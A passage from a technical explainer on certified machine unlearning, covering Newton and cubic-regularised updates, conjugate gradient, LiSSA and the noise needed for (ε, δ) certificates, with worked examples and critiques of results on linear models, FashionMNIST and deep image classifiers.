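| Hidden noise-free model | Whole sequence | 1/n | √m/n | 2 |
| Published noisy model | Each release | 1/n | 1/n | 2 |
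| Published noisy model | Whole sequence | 1/n | √m/n | 3 |

If the model is kept hidden and the guarantee applies to each release separately, one update step leaves an error of about 1/√n. The noise that hides this error is equally small and hardly affects predictions.

To cover a sequence of m deletions, where m is a fixed share of n, the owner would have to multiply that noise by √m, and the noise would then no longer shrink as n grows. A second step reduces the error to 1/n, and the noise shrinks with it.

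Without a hidden model, each update starts from weights that already contain noise, so the noise adds to the starting error. When d is about as large as n, noise of 1/√n on each of the d weights adds up to a vector whose length does not shrink as n grows, and one step from that far away is not accurate enough. The owner therefore aims for an error of 1/n, which allows noise of 1/n per weight. The next update then starts close to its target and takes two steps.

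A guarantee that covers the whole sequence of deletions without keeping a hidden model requires the larger noise again. Starting from a model with that much noise, two steps reduce the error to the order of 1/n, which can still be a few times too large, and a third step brings it within the target. Shang and colleagues also construct cases in which fewer steps miss the target at these noise levels.

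The certificate is valid even if the data are not typical. After each step, the owner measures the gradient residual on the retained data and divides its length by the minimum curvature, which the penalty guarantees. The result is an upper limit on the distance to the retrained model. If the limit is still too high after the permitted steps, the owner continues with gradient descent until it is low enough. The assumptions about the data, which include normally distributed features, are needed only to prove that these extra steps are rarely necessary and that accuracy hardly suffers.

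The proofs assume that nobody chooses a deletion in response to an earlier release. They also cover only the published weights, so the number of steps or the time taken might reveal something. Even the whole-sequence guarantee does not necessarily prevent someone from learning something by comparing successive models.

### Conjugate gradient

Each Newton step needs the vector s that solves Hs = g, where g is the current gradient. Shang and colleagues find it from Hessian–vector products by the conjugate gradient method, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952:

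1. Start with s = 0. The remainder r, which is the part of g that Hs does not yet match, is then g itself. Use it as the first search direction q.
2. Compute the product Hq.
3. Move s by αq, where α = rᵀr / qᵀHq. This is the best distance to travel in that direction. Subtract αHq from r.
4. Choose the next direction by adding to the new remainder a multiple of the old direction. The multiple is the new rᵀr divided by the old one.
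5. Repeat from step 2 until r is short enough.

In the ridge regression section, the Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the gradient (3, 0) gave the answer (2, −1). With the same Hessian and gradient, the first direction q is (3, 0), and Hq is (6, 3). Then α = 9/18 = 0.5, so s becomes (1.5, 0) and the remainder becomes (0, −1.5). The next direction is (0, −1.5) + 0.25 × (3, 0) = (0.75, −1.5), so Hq is (0, −2.25) and α is 2/3. Then s becomes (2, −1) and the remainder becomes zero.

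The multiple in step 4 ensures that moving in a new direction never spoils the progress made in the old ones. In exact arithmetic the method therefore finishes within d iterations, and usually it gets close much sooner. How soon depends on the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are its curvatures along its principal directions. If κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, the number of iterations is at most about

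(√κ/2) · ln(2√κ · ‖g‖/tolerance)

Gradient descent, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, needs a number of steps proportional to κ instead of √κ. The table lists the number of steps needed to shrink the gradient by a factor of a million on a quadratic loss, with the best fixed step size for gradient descent.

| κ | Gradient descent steps | Conjugate gradient iterations, at most |
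|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 16 |
| 100 | 691 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 69,078 | 956 |

For a linear model, a step and an iteration take about the same amount of computation, because each multiplies the feature table by one vector and then the table's transpose by another.

### The experiments on long sequences

Shang and colleagues tested the method on ridge-penalised logistic regression with 1,200 artificial examples and 300 weights, deleting 300 examples one at a time. They kept no hidden model and set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For a guarantee on the whole sequence of deletions, they added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to each weight, compared with 0.009 for a guarantee on each release. The larger noise changes a typical score by about 0.15, while the scores vary by about 1.

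With the whole-sequence guarantee, gradient descent that searched for a good step size needed 125 times as many arithmetic operations as Newton steps with conjugate gradient. With a fixed step size, it needed 132 times as many. Both methods had to reach the same accuracy before each release. In ten runs totaling 3,000 deletions, the Newton method fell back on gradient descent 14 times, and its operation count includes that work.

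The data strongly favoured the Newton method. The features' variance was 1,000 times as large in one direction as in any other. Gradient descent has to keep its steps short enough for the steepest direction, so it progresses slowly along all the others. Conjugate gradient needs only about one extra iteration to handle a single outlying eigenvalue. The paper does not compare operation counts on evenly spread data, where the advantage would be much smaller.

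A separate experiment on evenly spread data measured how far the model's weights were from the retrained weights. At the 300th deletion, under the whole-sequence guarantee, the noisy starting model was on average 2.8 away. One Newton step cut the distance to about 0.12, and the final model was about 0.00002 away before noise was added. In a third experiment, the loss on new data stayed close to that of retrained models with the same noise, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from the noise.

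At this accuracy, the update is hard to tell apart from ordinary retraining with a good starting point, because the owner keeps all the retained data and optimises until the gradient almost vanishes. Zou and colleagues found that retraining by Newton's method took between 4 and 20 steps, so an update of one or two steps saves roughly 50% to 90% of the computation. This is far less than the several-hundredfold savings that Guo and colleagues measured against slower retraining.

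### When curvature is worth its price

An owner can also certify removal without a Hessian. In the method of Neel and colleagues, the owner starts from the previous model, takes a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the retained data and adds Gaussian noise before publishing. The proof requires each example's loss to be strongly convex, with upper bounds on its slope and curvature.

Errors level off with gradient steps for the same reason as with Newton steps. As long as at least half the data remains, a deletion moves the minimum by at most 4L/(λn), where L limits the slope and λ is the minimum curvature. Each gradient step then multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. With κ = 100, 115 steps per deletion shrink the distance tenfold, which keeps the error below about a ninth of 4L/(λn) after any number of deletions. With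 κ = 10,000, the same bound takes 11,500 steps per deletion.

The method works without a hidden model if the owner takes extra steps to undo the previous noise. Its basic version also allows people to choose deletions in response to earlier releases, which the proofs of Shang and colleagues do not cover. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the owner can add a penalty, though Neel and colleagues could then prove useful guarantees only with a hidden model. The proof relies on the curvature of each example's loss, so it also gives a worse result when d is comparable to n. The minimum curvature is then about 1/n and κ is about n, so the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows with the training set.

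Doikov and Koloskova (2026) prove in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* that using curvature gives an advantage on linear models. They assume a loss whose third derivative never exceeds a constant M times its second. Logistic regression and exponential loss meet this condition with M = 1. The penalty must be strongly convex or meet a somewhat weaker condition, and training must have reached the exact minimum.

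Their method adds a damping term to the Hessian in proportion to the current gradient. Far from the minimum the gradient is large and the steps are cautious, and close to it they become ordinary Newton steps. The method therefore works even when the retrained model is far away, where a plain Newton step can overshoot. For a strongly convex penalty, the number of steps grows as

M · √(γπ/μ) + ln(γπ/(μ·Δ))

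Here γ is the fraction of the data to be deleted, μ is the strength of the penalty, and Δ is the largest distance from the retrained model that the owner will accept. π is the length of the forget set's gradient at the trained model, including the penalty's part, and is small when the model predicts the deleted examples well. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to ‖A‖²/μ, where A is the retained feature table and ‖A‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the product of A and its transpose. The number of Newton steps does not include this factor.

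The two counts are not directly comparable because they measure μ differently. For the Newton method, μ is the strength of the penalty relative to the curvature of the data. An ordinary ridge penalty is weaker by this measure when the data have a large eigenvalue, so the Newton count again depends partly on ‖A‖², but only under a square root.

The noise also depends on the data. It is smaller in directions where the retained examples vary a lot and larger where they vary little, much as the Hessian shapes the effect of the noise that Guo and colleagues add to the training loss. The paper contains no experiments.

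It also counts a Newton step as one pass over the data, the same as a gradient step. In practice, a Newton step solved by conjugate gradient takes many passes. With κ = 10,000, three solves at the accuracy in the table above take up to about 2,900 passes, compared with 69,000 for gradient descent. With κ = 4, two solves take up to 32 passes and gradient descent takes 27, so using the Hessian doesn't help. It is worthwhile when the eigenvalues are widely spread, which is common when features overlap or have very different scales.

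All these methods need a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, drop the condition altogether and make no assumption about the loss. The owner shortens the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, and then trains for T further steps on the retained data. At each step the owner shortens the gradient to at most C₁, moves against it by γ times its length, where γ is now the step size, and adds Gaussian noise with variance

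σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

This works because the noise hides whether the procedure started from the original model or the retrained one. After the shortening, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. The steps use only retained data, and because the gradients have limited length, each step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁. The combined noise from all the steps is enough to cover this gap, whatever the shape of the loss. Beyond T = C₀/(γC₁), taking more steps requires more noise per step.

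Because this method assumes nothing, its noise has to hide the length of the whole model, while the noise in a Newton update has to hide only a small error. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added over all the steps has a standard deviation of at least 10C₀ per weight, however many steps the owner takes. That is about as much as the 9.7C₀ needed to hide the original model by adding noise once. The advantage of adding noise in steps is that training between them can recover some of the lost accuracy. Shortening the gradients to a limit C₁ restricts this recovery, but a higher C₁ requires more noise. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice and report better accuracy on neural networks than earlier certified baselines.

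## A small convolutional network: a Hessian that cannot be inverted

Neural networks do not have the strongly convex loss that the earlier Newton updates rely on, so their Hessian may have no inverse. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the update on a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network has 20,728 parameters, few enough for its whole Hessian to fit in memory, which made it possible to run the full Newton update. After the update with the two standard repairs for a Hessian that has no inverse, the network did no better than guessing.

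### Why trained networks have flat directions

If one of the Hessian's eigenvalues is zero, the loss is flat in the corresponding direction and the matrix has no inverse.

Networks have flat directions partly because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Suppose a model predicts the number ab for every input, where a and b are its two parameters, and the training targets are 0.9 and 1.1. The average squared error is lowest wherever ab = 1, for example at a = b = 1. Raising a slightly and lowering b to keep ab = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. If the loss is half the average squared error, the Hessian at a = b = 1 has two rows of (1, 1) and eigenvalues 2 and 0.

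Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If a unit outputs zero for every training image, small changes to its weights do not change the loss either.

Curvature also shrinks as training makes the model more confident. In logistic regression, each example's curvature includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. Classification networks behave similarly, so an image the network classifies confidently adds almost no curvature. Bui and colleagues found that the rank of their network's Hessian, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, fell rapidly as training converged.

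A deletion can even turn a flat direction into one that curves downward. Deleting the target 1.1 from the ab model's training data leaves a Hessian on the remaining target with eigenvalues of 2.1 and −0.1 at a = b = 1. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which reduces ab and brings the prediction closer to 0.9. A Newton step moves toward a point where the gradient is zero, even if that point is a maximum, as it is in a direction of negative curvature.

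Larger networks show the same pattern, with most eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) explains that the training problem is close to a highly symmetric one in which many eigenvalues are exactly zero or equal. The small difference between the two problems spreads the eigenvalues into clusters. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the eigenvalues of a 120-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI and found some that were large and negative.

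### How a tiny eigenvalue lengthens the step

Along each principal direction of the Hessian, the Newton step is the gradient in that direction divided by the eigenvalue. Suppose a model has two such directions. In the steep one, the eigenvalue is 2 and the gradient is 0.2, so the step is 0.2/2 = 0.1. In the flat one, the eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the gradient is 0.01, so the step is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, a thousand times as long despite the smaller gradient.

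A move of 100 would be correct if the curvature of the loss stayed constant along the whole step. In a network, the curvature changes over much shorter distances, so the step ends far outside the region where the Hessian is accurate.

One standard repair is the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero and inverts the rest. If the flat direction in the example had an eigenvalue of zero, the pseudoinverse would move the model by 0.1 in the other direction and 0 in the flat one. But the eigenvalue is 0.0001, so the model still moves by 100 in the flat direction. In practice, it is hard to tell a zero eigenvalue from a nearly zero one. *HessFormer* (2025), which describes software for estimating the eigenvalues of very large models, found a cluster of eigenvalues around 10⁻⁶ and could not determine whether they were zero.

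The other repair is damping, which adds a positive constant γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 10⁻³, the moves in the example are 0.1 and 9.1, so the flat direction still dominates. With γ = 1, they are 0.067 and 0.01, but the steep direction's move is now a third too small. If an eigenvalue is negative, a small γ can make the update worse. For example, adding 0.001 to −0.00099 leaves 0.00001, and dividing by that multiplies the gradient by 100,000.

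*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cites earlier findings that a network's gradient lies mostly along the few directions with large eigenvalues, so its components in the flat directions are often small. But a network may have thousands of flat directions, and small components divided by near-zero eigenvalues can add up to a very long step.

### Damping in proportion to the distance moved

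Bui and colleagues choose the damping by cubic regularisation, a method Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak published in 2006. The method replaces the Newton update's approximation of the loss with an upper bound.

Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the average loss on the retained data, and let s be the step. The Newton update minimises gᵀs + ½sᵀHs, which is the change in the loss if the Hessian stays constant. Suppose instead that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. After the model has moved a distance t, the curvature can exceed the original by at most Mt. Adding up this excess over the whole step raises the loss by at most M‖s‖³/6. The true change in the loss is therefore at most

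gᵀs + ½sᵀHs + (M/6)‖s‖³

To minimise this bound:

1. Differentiate it with respect to s. The gradient of ‖s‖³ is 3‖s‖s, so the cubic term contributes (M/2)‖s‖s.
2. Set the total to zero, which gives g + Hs + (M/2)‖s‖s = 0.
3. Solve for the step, which gives s = −(H + γI)⁻¹g with γ = (M/2)‖s‖.

The result is a damped Newton update with damping equal to the constant M/2 times the length of the step, so long steps are heavily damped and very short ones are close to ordinary Newton steps. The bound equals the true loss at s = 0 and is never below it, so the step that minimises the bound cannot raise the loss on the retained data.

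The formula for γ contains the length of the step, which itself depends on γ, so the algorithm searches for a γ that satisfies the formula. It starts just above the value above which every eigenvalue of H + γI is positive. As γ grows, the step gets shorter and 2γ/M, the step length the formula requires, gets longer, so the two are equal at a single value of γ.

In the two-direction example with M = 5, a damping of γ = 0.001 is too weak, because it corresponds to a distance of 0.0004 but gives a step of length 9.1. A damping of 1 is too strong, since it corresponds to a distance of 0.4 but gives a step of only 0.067. The distance and the step length are equal at γ ≈ 0.245, where both are about 0.098. The model then moves by 0.089 in the steep direction, which is 89% of the Newton move, and by 0.041 in the flat direction, where the Newton move is 100.

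### Results on FashionMNIST

Bui and colleagues tested two kinds of deletion. In one, they removed a random 80% of the training images, enough to noticeably change the retrained network. In the other, they removed every image of one category. They set M = 5, used a damping of 10⁻³ for the standard damped update, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | Random 80% deleted: test accuracy | One category deleted: accuracy on deleted images | One category deleted: test accuracy | One category deleted: length of update |
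|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.84% | 85.96% | 88.38% | – |
| Retrained | 84.88% | 0% | 81.30% | – |
| Pseudoinverse | 9.49% | 1.44% | 8.39% | 3,709 |
| Damping of 10⁻³ | 8.89% | 0.52% | 9.28% | 839 |
| Cubic step | 85.20% | 1.37% | 79.15% | 0.36 |
| Stochastic cubic steps | 85.05% | 0.14% | 81.01% | 0.38 |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, so the updates using the pseudoinverse and the small damping destroyed the network's ability to classify images. The low accuracy on the deleted images after these updates is part of that damage. The lengths of these updates also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 3,365 and 743, nearly as large as the averages.

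A network retrained without one category mislabels every test image in that category, so it scores only 81%. The cubic step came within about two points of the retrained network's score, and within half a point after the random deletion.

With M = 5 and a step of 0.36, the cubic method's damping is 2.5 × 0.36 = 0.9, which is 900 times the 10⁻³ used in the standard damped update. Because the cubic method took only one step, a plain damped update with γ = 0.9 would have produced the same network, so 10⁻³ was far too small for this network. The cubic method's advantage is that it finds a suitable value automatically.

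The damping value differs from request to request. When the team deleted one category over 60 rounds, the damping fell until about the fiftieth round and then rose again. A fixed value would have been too strong for some rounds or too weak for others.

The owner still has to choose M, because nobody can measure how fast a network's Hessian changes over the whole parameter space. Bui and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and raising it if the updates fail to converge. In their tests, accuracy was about the same across a range of values of M.

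They also ran a membership inference attack, an attempt to distinguish training images from new ones by the network's losses. It did little better than chance even against the original network, so it could not show whether an update had removed anything.

### The stochastic version

The stochastic version avoids forming the Hessian by using Hessian–vector products on small batches of images. On FashionMNIST, each round works as follows:

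1. Draw two separate random batches from the retained set, 128 images for the gradient g and 64 for the Hessian H.
2. Add a random vector of length 0.1 to g.
3. Start from s = 0 and take five gradient descent steps on the cubic bound. Each one replaces s with s − η(g + Hs + (M/2)‖s‖s), where η is the learning rate from training. The term Hs takes one Hessian–vector product.
4. Add s to the parameters and start the next round with fresh batches.

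The published settings list 20 rounds. Beyond the network itself, the method needs memory for only about two vectors of length d, so it can also run on language models. In Bui and colleagues' paper, the main text omits the cubic term from the formula in step 3, and the pseudocode has M‖s‖s instead of (M/2)‖s‖s, which doubles the damping.

The random vector in step 2 matters when the loss curves downward in a direction along which the gradient is zero. The ab model after the deletion of the 1.1 is an example. The gradient there is (0.1, 0.1), so gradient descent lowers both parameters equally and never raises one while lowering the other, although that would also reduce the loss. A small random vector is enough to start movement in that direction. Random vectors with lengths from 0.001 to 10 gave similar accuracy, but a length of 100 reduced test accuracy to 37%.

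With a learning rate of 0.01, five steps can move the parameters along a flat direction by only about 0.05 times the gradient, however small the eigenvalue, so the short loop prevents the blow-up even without the cubic term. For an eigenvalue of 2, the loop moves the parameters by 0.048 times the gradient, while a Newton step would move them by 0.5 times the gradient. At these settings, the method is close to ordinary gradient descent.

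Ordinary gradient descent on the retained images, however, barely removed the category. After five passes, the network still labelled 84.69% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 0.14% for the stochastic method. A possible reason appears in an appendix, where Bui and colleagues report that it helped to add a small negated gradient of the forget set. This directly raises the loss on the deleted images and keeps the model from getting stuck at the original solution. They do not give the size of this addition or results without it, so it is unclear how much of the removal is due to the Hessian.

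### Where the time goes

One deletion with the full cubic method took 6,355 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Retraining took 61 seconds, and the stochastic version took 36 seconds.

The damping search accounts for little of the 6,355 seconds. All three methods need the same Hessian. The pseudoinverse took 6,186 seconds and the fixed damping 6,229, and times varied by hundreds of seconds between runs.

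The 2024 preprint *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* attributes the running time to computing and inverting the Hessian, and computing it probably takes most of that time. Solving for a Newton step at this size takes about 3 × 10¹² operations (see the earlier table of Hessian sizes), which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. Unlike a linear model's Hessian, a network's is not a simple product of feature tables, so software typically builds it one column at a time, with a Hessian–vector product for each. Building 20,728 columns in about 6,200 seconds works out to about 0.3 seconds per column.

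The stochastic version took 36 seconds and retraining took 61, so it saved less than half of the retraining time. Its time is surprisingly long for 20 rounds, which would need only 20 gradients and 100 Hessian–vector products, because retraining processes more than 5,000 batches in 61 seconds. The timed runs probably used more rounds than the 20 in the listed settings.

DELETE, which uses no second derivatives, has the original network produce new labels for the deleted images and trains on them for one pass. It took 0.9 seconds and reached 81.00% test accuracy after one category was deleted, close to the retrained network's 81.30%. Preparing one correction vector per image, as Qiao and colleagues propose, would be far slower than any of these methods, taking 468 hours for this network and dataset according to Bui and colleagues.

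### Why the cubic step has no certificate

Bui and colleagues prove that repeated cubic steps converge to a point where the norm of the retained loss's gradient is below a chosen tolerance and the loss does not curve strongly downward in any direction. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 10,000 times as many for gradient descent.

The theorem concerns the loss on the retained data and does not bound the distance to the retrained model, so the method has no (ε, δ) certificate. The 2024 preprint left a certificate to future work, and the 2026 version does not provide one.

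The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a Hessian that changes smoothly, but the Hessian of a network with ReLU units can jump at the units' kinks. The theorem also requires a large enough M. Bui and colleagues put the smallest valid value at about 70 for the test with 60 rounds, but the results in the table use M = 5.

Even a proved bound on the distance between the updated and retrained networks would have to be very small to be useful. If the bound were 0.36, the length of the cubic step, the classical Gaussian formula at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7 in each parameter. The noise vector would have a length of about 250, roughly 700 times that of the update, and would probably ruin the network.

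Doikov and Koloskova give a certificate for their damped Newton method, but they prove its fast convergence only for linear models. For other models, they suggest shaping the noise by the Hessian at the starting point, which requires that Hessian to be positive definite. A trained network's Hessian usually isn't, and a small positive eigenvalue would make the noise in the corresponding direction very large.

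### When the model fits every example

A tiny eigenvalue can make the step far too long, but in a model that fits all its training data perfectly, the step can have length zero. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models with so many parameters that they can reach zero loss on every example. At zero loss, the gradient of each example's loss is also zero, including for examples in the forget set. The paper proves that methods based on these gradients leave such a model unchanged, apart from any added noise. Changing the Hessian doesn't help, because any matrix times a zero gradient gives a zero step.

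Consider a linear model with two weights and no penalty. Example 1 has features (1, 0) and target 1, and example 2 has features (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1) fit both exactly. If we delete example 2, the gradient on example 1 is zero at these weights, so the Newton update leaves them unchanged. But example 1 does not constrain the second weight, which is 1 only because of the deleted example.

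The usual target for removal, a model that minimises the loss on the retained data, does not rule this out. The weights (1, 1) already minimise the loss on example 1, as do (1, 0) and (1, 50). Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that minimises the retained loss. If simplicity means the shortest weight vector, the target here is (1, 0).

To reach it, their method looks for a change to the parameters that makes the model simpler without affecting its predictions on the retained data. To keep those predictions approximately fixed, it requires the change to be at right angles to the gradient of the model's prediction for each retained example. Unlike the gradients of the loss, these gradients do not vanish when the model fits the data. In the example, the gradient of the prediction for example 1 is its feature vector, (1, 0), so only the second weight may change.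 Setting that weight to zero gives the shortest weight vector, (1, 0). For a network, the predictions stay the same only approximately, and only for small changes.

The Newton update can also reach this model if training includes a small penalty. Suppose training adds a fixed penalty of 0.0005‖w‖², which contributes 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The trained weights are then very close to (1, 1), and the prediction for example 2 is about 0.001 too low. The forget gradient on the second weight is therefore about −0.001, and the retained Hessian's entry for that weight is 0.001. The update divides the gradient by this entry, which moves the weight by about −1, to zero.

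The long move along the flat direction is correct here, and damping would wrongly shorten it. A damping of 10⁻³ doubles the divisor, so the second weight stops at about 0.5 and half of the deleted example's effect remains. With a damping of 0.9, the weight would hardly move. The prediction for example 1 would be almost the same in every case, so accuracy on the retained data would not reveal the difference. The cubic step on FashionMNIST used a damping of about 0.9, and we likewise cannot tell from its test accuracy whether traces of the deleted images remain in the network's flat directions.

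## Deep image classifiers: a certificate without convexity, and how loose it is

Bui and colleagues used a damped Newton step successfully on a small network but could not certify it. Zhang and colleagues, whose method estimates the retrained model and then adds noise, apply a similar step to larger image classifiers. They prove an upper bound on its error that does not require a convex loss. The bound is so loose that the noise needed to match it would make the network useless, so their experiments use far less noise than ε = 1 would require.

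### Damping and a cap on the weights

Without a convex loss, two things can make the error of a Newton update arbitrarily large. A tiny eigenvalue of the Hessian H can make the step far too long, and the retrained model can lie a long way from the original one. Zhang and colleagues limit both:

- They add damping λ to every eigenvalue of H, and require λ to be larger than ‖H‖, the size of the largest eigenvalue, positive or negative. Every damped eigenvalue is then positive, and the smallest is λ + λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H.
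- They cap the length of the parameter vector at C during training. Whenever a training step takes the vector past C, the owner scales it back. The original and retrained models then both lie in a ball of radius C, so they are at most 2C apart.

The error limit follows in three steps:

1. Between the original and the retrained model, the gradient changes by the average Hessian along the line joining them, multiplied by the distance.
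2. The update uses H + λI instead of that average Hessian. The two differ by at most λ, from the damping, plus MC, from the change in the Hessian along the line. M limits how fast the Hessian can change.
3. Multiplying this difference by the greatest possible distance, 2C, and dividing by the smallest damped eigenvalue gives

distance to the retrained model ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the retrained model, which may be false if training stops early or the cap restricts the weights. A longer version of the limit therefore adds terms for the leftover gradient.

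The experiments used C = 10 for a small network and C = 20 for two larger ones. These caps changed test accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### Estimating the step by sampling

The largest network, ResNet-18, has a Hessian that would fill about 500 terabytes. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing it by using LiSSA, a sampling method that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016) introduced in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* for training convex models.

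Let A be the damped Hessian H + λI, let g be the average gradient of the forget set, and let K be a number at least as large as any eigenvalue of A on any single example. LiSSA estimates A⁻¹g as follows:

1. Start with p = g.
2. Draw a random retained example or small batch, and multiply its damped Hessian by p. This takes one Hessian–vector product.
3. Divide the result by K, subtract it from p, and add g. This is the new p.
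4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for s rounds, then divide p by K.

The owner multiplies the answer by m/(n − m) and adds it to the weights. This factor is needed because the loss is an average, so at the minimum the retained set's average gradient is −m/(n − m) times the forget set's.

With one parameter, A is a single number. Suppose A = 2, g = 3 and K = 4. The correct answer is g/A = 1.5. Each round replaces p with 3 + p/2, so p goes from 3 to 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and approaches 6. Dividing 6 by K gives 1.5.

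The recursion sums the geometric series g(1 + q + q² + …), where q = 1 − A/K. If q is between −1 and 1, the sum is g/(1 − q) = gK/A. With many parameters, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. A negative eigenvalue makes q greater than 1, so p grows without limit. Damping therefore keeps the recursion stable and also shortens the step.

The error shrinks most slowly in flat directions, because q is closest to 1 there. For one of the larger networks, Zhang and colleagues used λ = 200, K = 20,000 and 1,000 rounds. With these settings, q is 0.99 in a direction with no curvature of its own, and the error after 1,000 rounds is about 0.004% of its starting value.

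Each batch is independent of the current p, so on average p follows the same path as it would with the full Hessian. Single runs still vary, so Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds each, with one image per round. Their estimates for a digit classifier were accurate even though the 50,000 draws could not cover all 55,000 training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

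Inverse Hessian-vector products are harder to estimate for deep networks. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small, but that it can work on large models if the damping is large enough. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), accurate results often take thousands of iterations.

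### What the sampled step costs

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the update takes on the order of sd² + md operations. The md term is for computing the forget set's gradient. That gradient can replace the retained gradient only at a minimum of the loss, so each deletion after the first needs the full retained gradient.

The sd² term counts s multiplications of a d-by-d matrix by a vector. Hessian–vector products can be computed without forming the matrix, which reduces the term to about sbd with b images per round. For ResNet-18, with 1,000 rounds of 128 images each, this is about 1.4 × 10¹² instead of 10¹⁷. The true count is higher because a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image, but still far below 10¹⁷.

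On the smallest network, the sampled method was 470 times faster than solving with the full Hessian. The full Hessians of the other two networks did not fit in memory, so the same comparison was not possible.

### A limit that leaving the model alone also meets

Raising λ lowers the error limit, and the paper recommends this to reduce the noise. But as λ grows, 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min) approaches 2C and the update shrinks to zero. Any two models inside the cap are at most 2C apart, so the original model meets a limit of 2C without any update.

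The formula also equals 2C multiplied by 1 + (MC − λ_min)/(λ + λ_min), so it exceeds 2C whenever λ_min is less than MC. This includes every loss that is flat or curves downward in some direction. For such a network, the theorem never gives a smaller limit for the updated model than for the untouched one. With the settings for the smallest network (C = 10, M = 1, λ = 1 and λ_min = 0), the formula gives 220, while 2C is 20.

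Zhang and colleagues measured the real error on All-CNN, a network built from convolutional layers, after deleting images from CIFAR-10. The error is the distance between the updated and retrained weights.

| Damping λ | Error limit | Measured error | Measured error without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 | 46.89 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 | 46.76 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 | 46.72 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 | 46.71 |
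| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 | 46.70 |

The limits level off at about 43.5 instead of 2C = 40 because they include allowances for sampling and unfinished training. The measured error barely changes with damping. It is lowest, at 26.17, when λ = 10,000. There is almost no update at that value, so 26.17 must be roughly the distance between the original and retrained models. At every damping value, the updated model was about as far from the retrained one as the original was. The cap did much more than the update to bring the models together.

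The limits also depend on guessed constants. The theorem needs M and a similar constant L, which caps how fast the gradient can change, and nobody can compute useful values of either for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues treat both as adjustable settings, set them to 1, and acknowledge that the resulting certification level may be imprecise. Their appendix lists λ_min as 0, but the five limits in the table fit the formula only with λ_min = 0.1. That value would mean that the loss curves upward in every direction, which is rare for trained networks. A later version of the paper also corrected the error limit itself.

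The condition that λ exceed ‖H‖ failed in at least one experiment. For the smallest network, the paper reports ‖H‖ of about 12 and uses λ = 1. It argues that a smaller λ still gives a valid, though higher, limit. But if H has an eigenvalue below −1, H + λI has a negative eigenvalue when λ = 1, and the proof no longer applies.

The limit does not depend on the number of deleted examples either. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage for long sequences of deletions, but it also means that removing one image takes as much noise as removing 10,000.

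### How much noise the certificate needs

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise per parameter, σ, is about 4.84 times the error limit, and the whole noise vector has a length of about σ√d. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, so √d is about 3,350 and the noise vector is about 16,000 times as long as the error it has to hide.

With C = 20, the error limit is at least 40, so σ is about 194 and the noise vector is about 650,000 long. The weight vector's length is at most 20, so a typical weight is about 0.006. The noise vector would be no longer than the weight vector only if the error limit were about 0.001, some 30,000 times lower than the smallest limit the theorem can give.

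The experiments used a σ of 0.001 for ResNet-18 and All-CNN and 0.01 for the smallest network. The noise on ResNet-18 has a length of about 3.3, a sixth of the cap. Zhang and colleagues chose the noise first, to keep the networks accurate, and then calculated the ε and δ it could support. They report an ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1.

These figures guarantee almost nothing. With δ = 1, any two procedures satisfy the inequalities, because no probability exceeds 1. Qiao and colleagues used the same weak setting of ε = 100 for their convolutional network. These values of ε are also too low, because the classical formula fails when ε is large. For the smallest network, with an error limit of 20 and δ = 0.1, Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 2 million.

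The noise is also far larger than the update. The ResNet-18 experiment used λ = 2,000 and deleted 1,000 of 73,257 images, so m/(n − m) is about 0.014. If the forget set's average gradient has length 1, the update is about 0.000007 long. The noise is then nearly 500,000 times as long, so almost all of the change to the model is random.

### Accuracy after deletion

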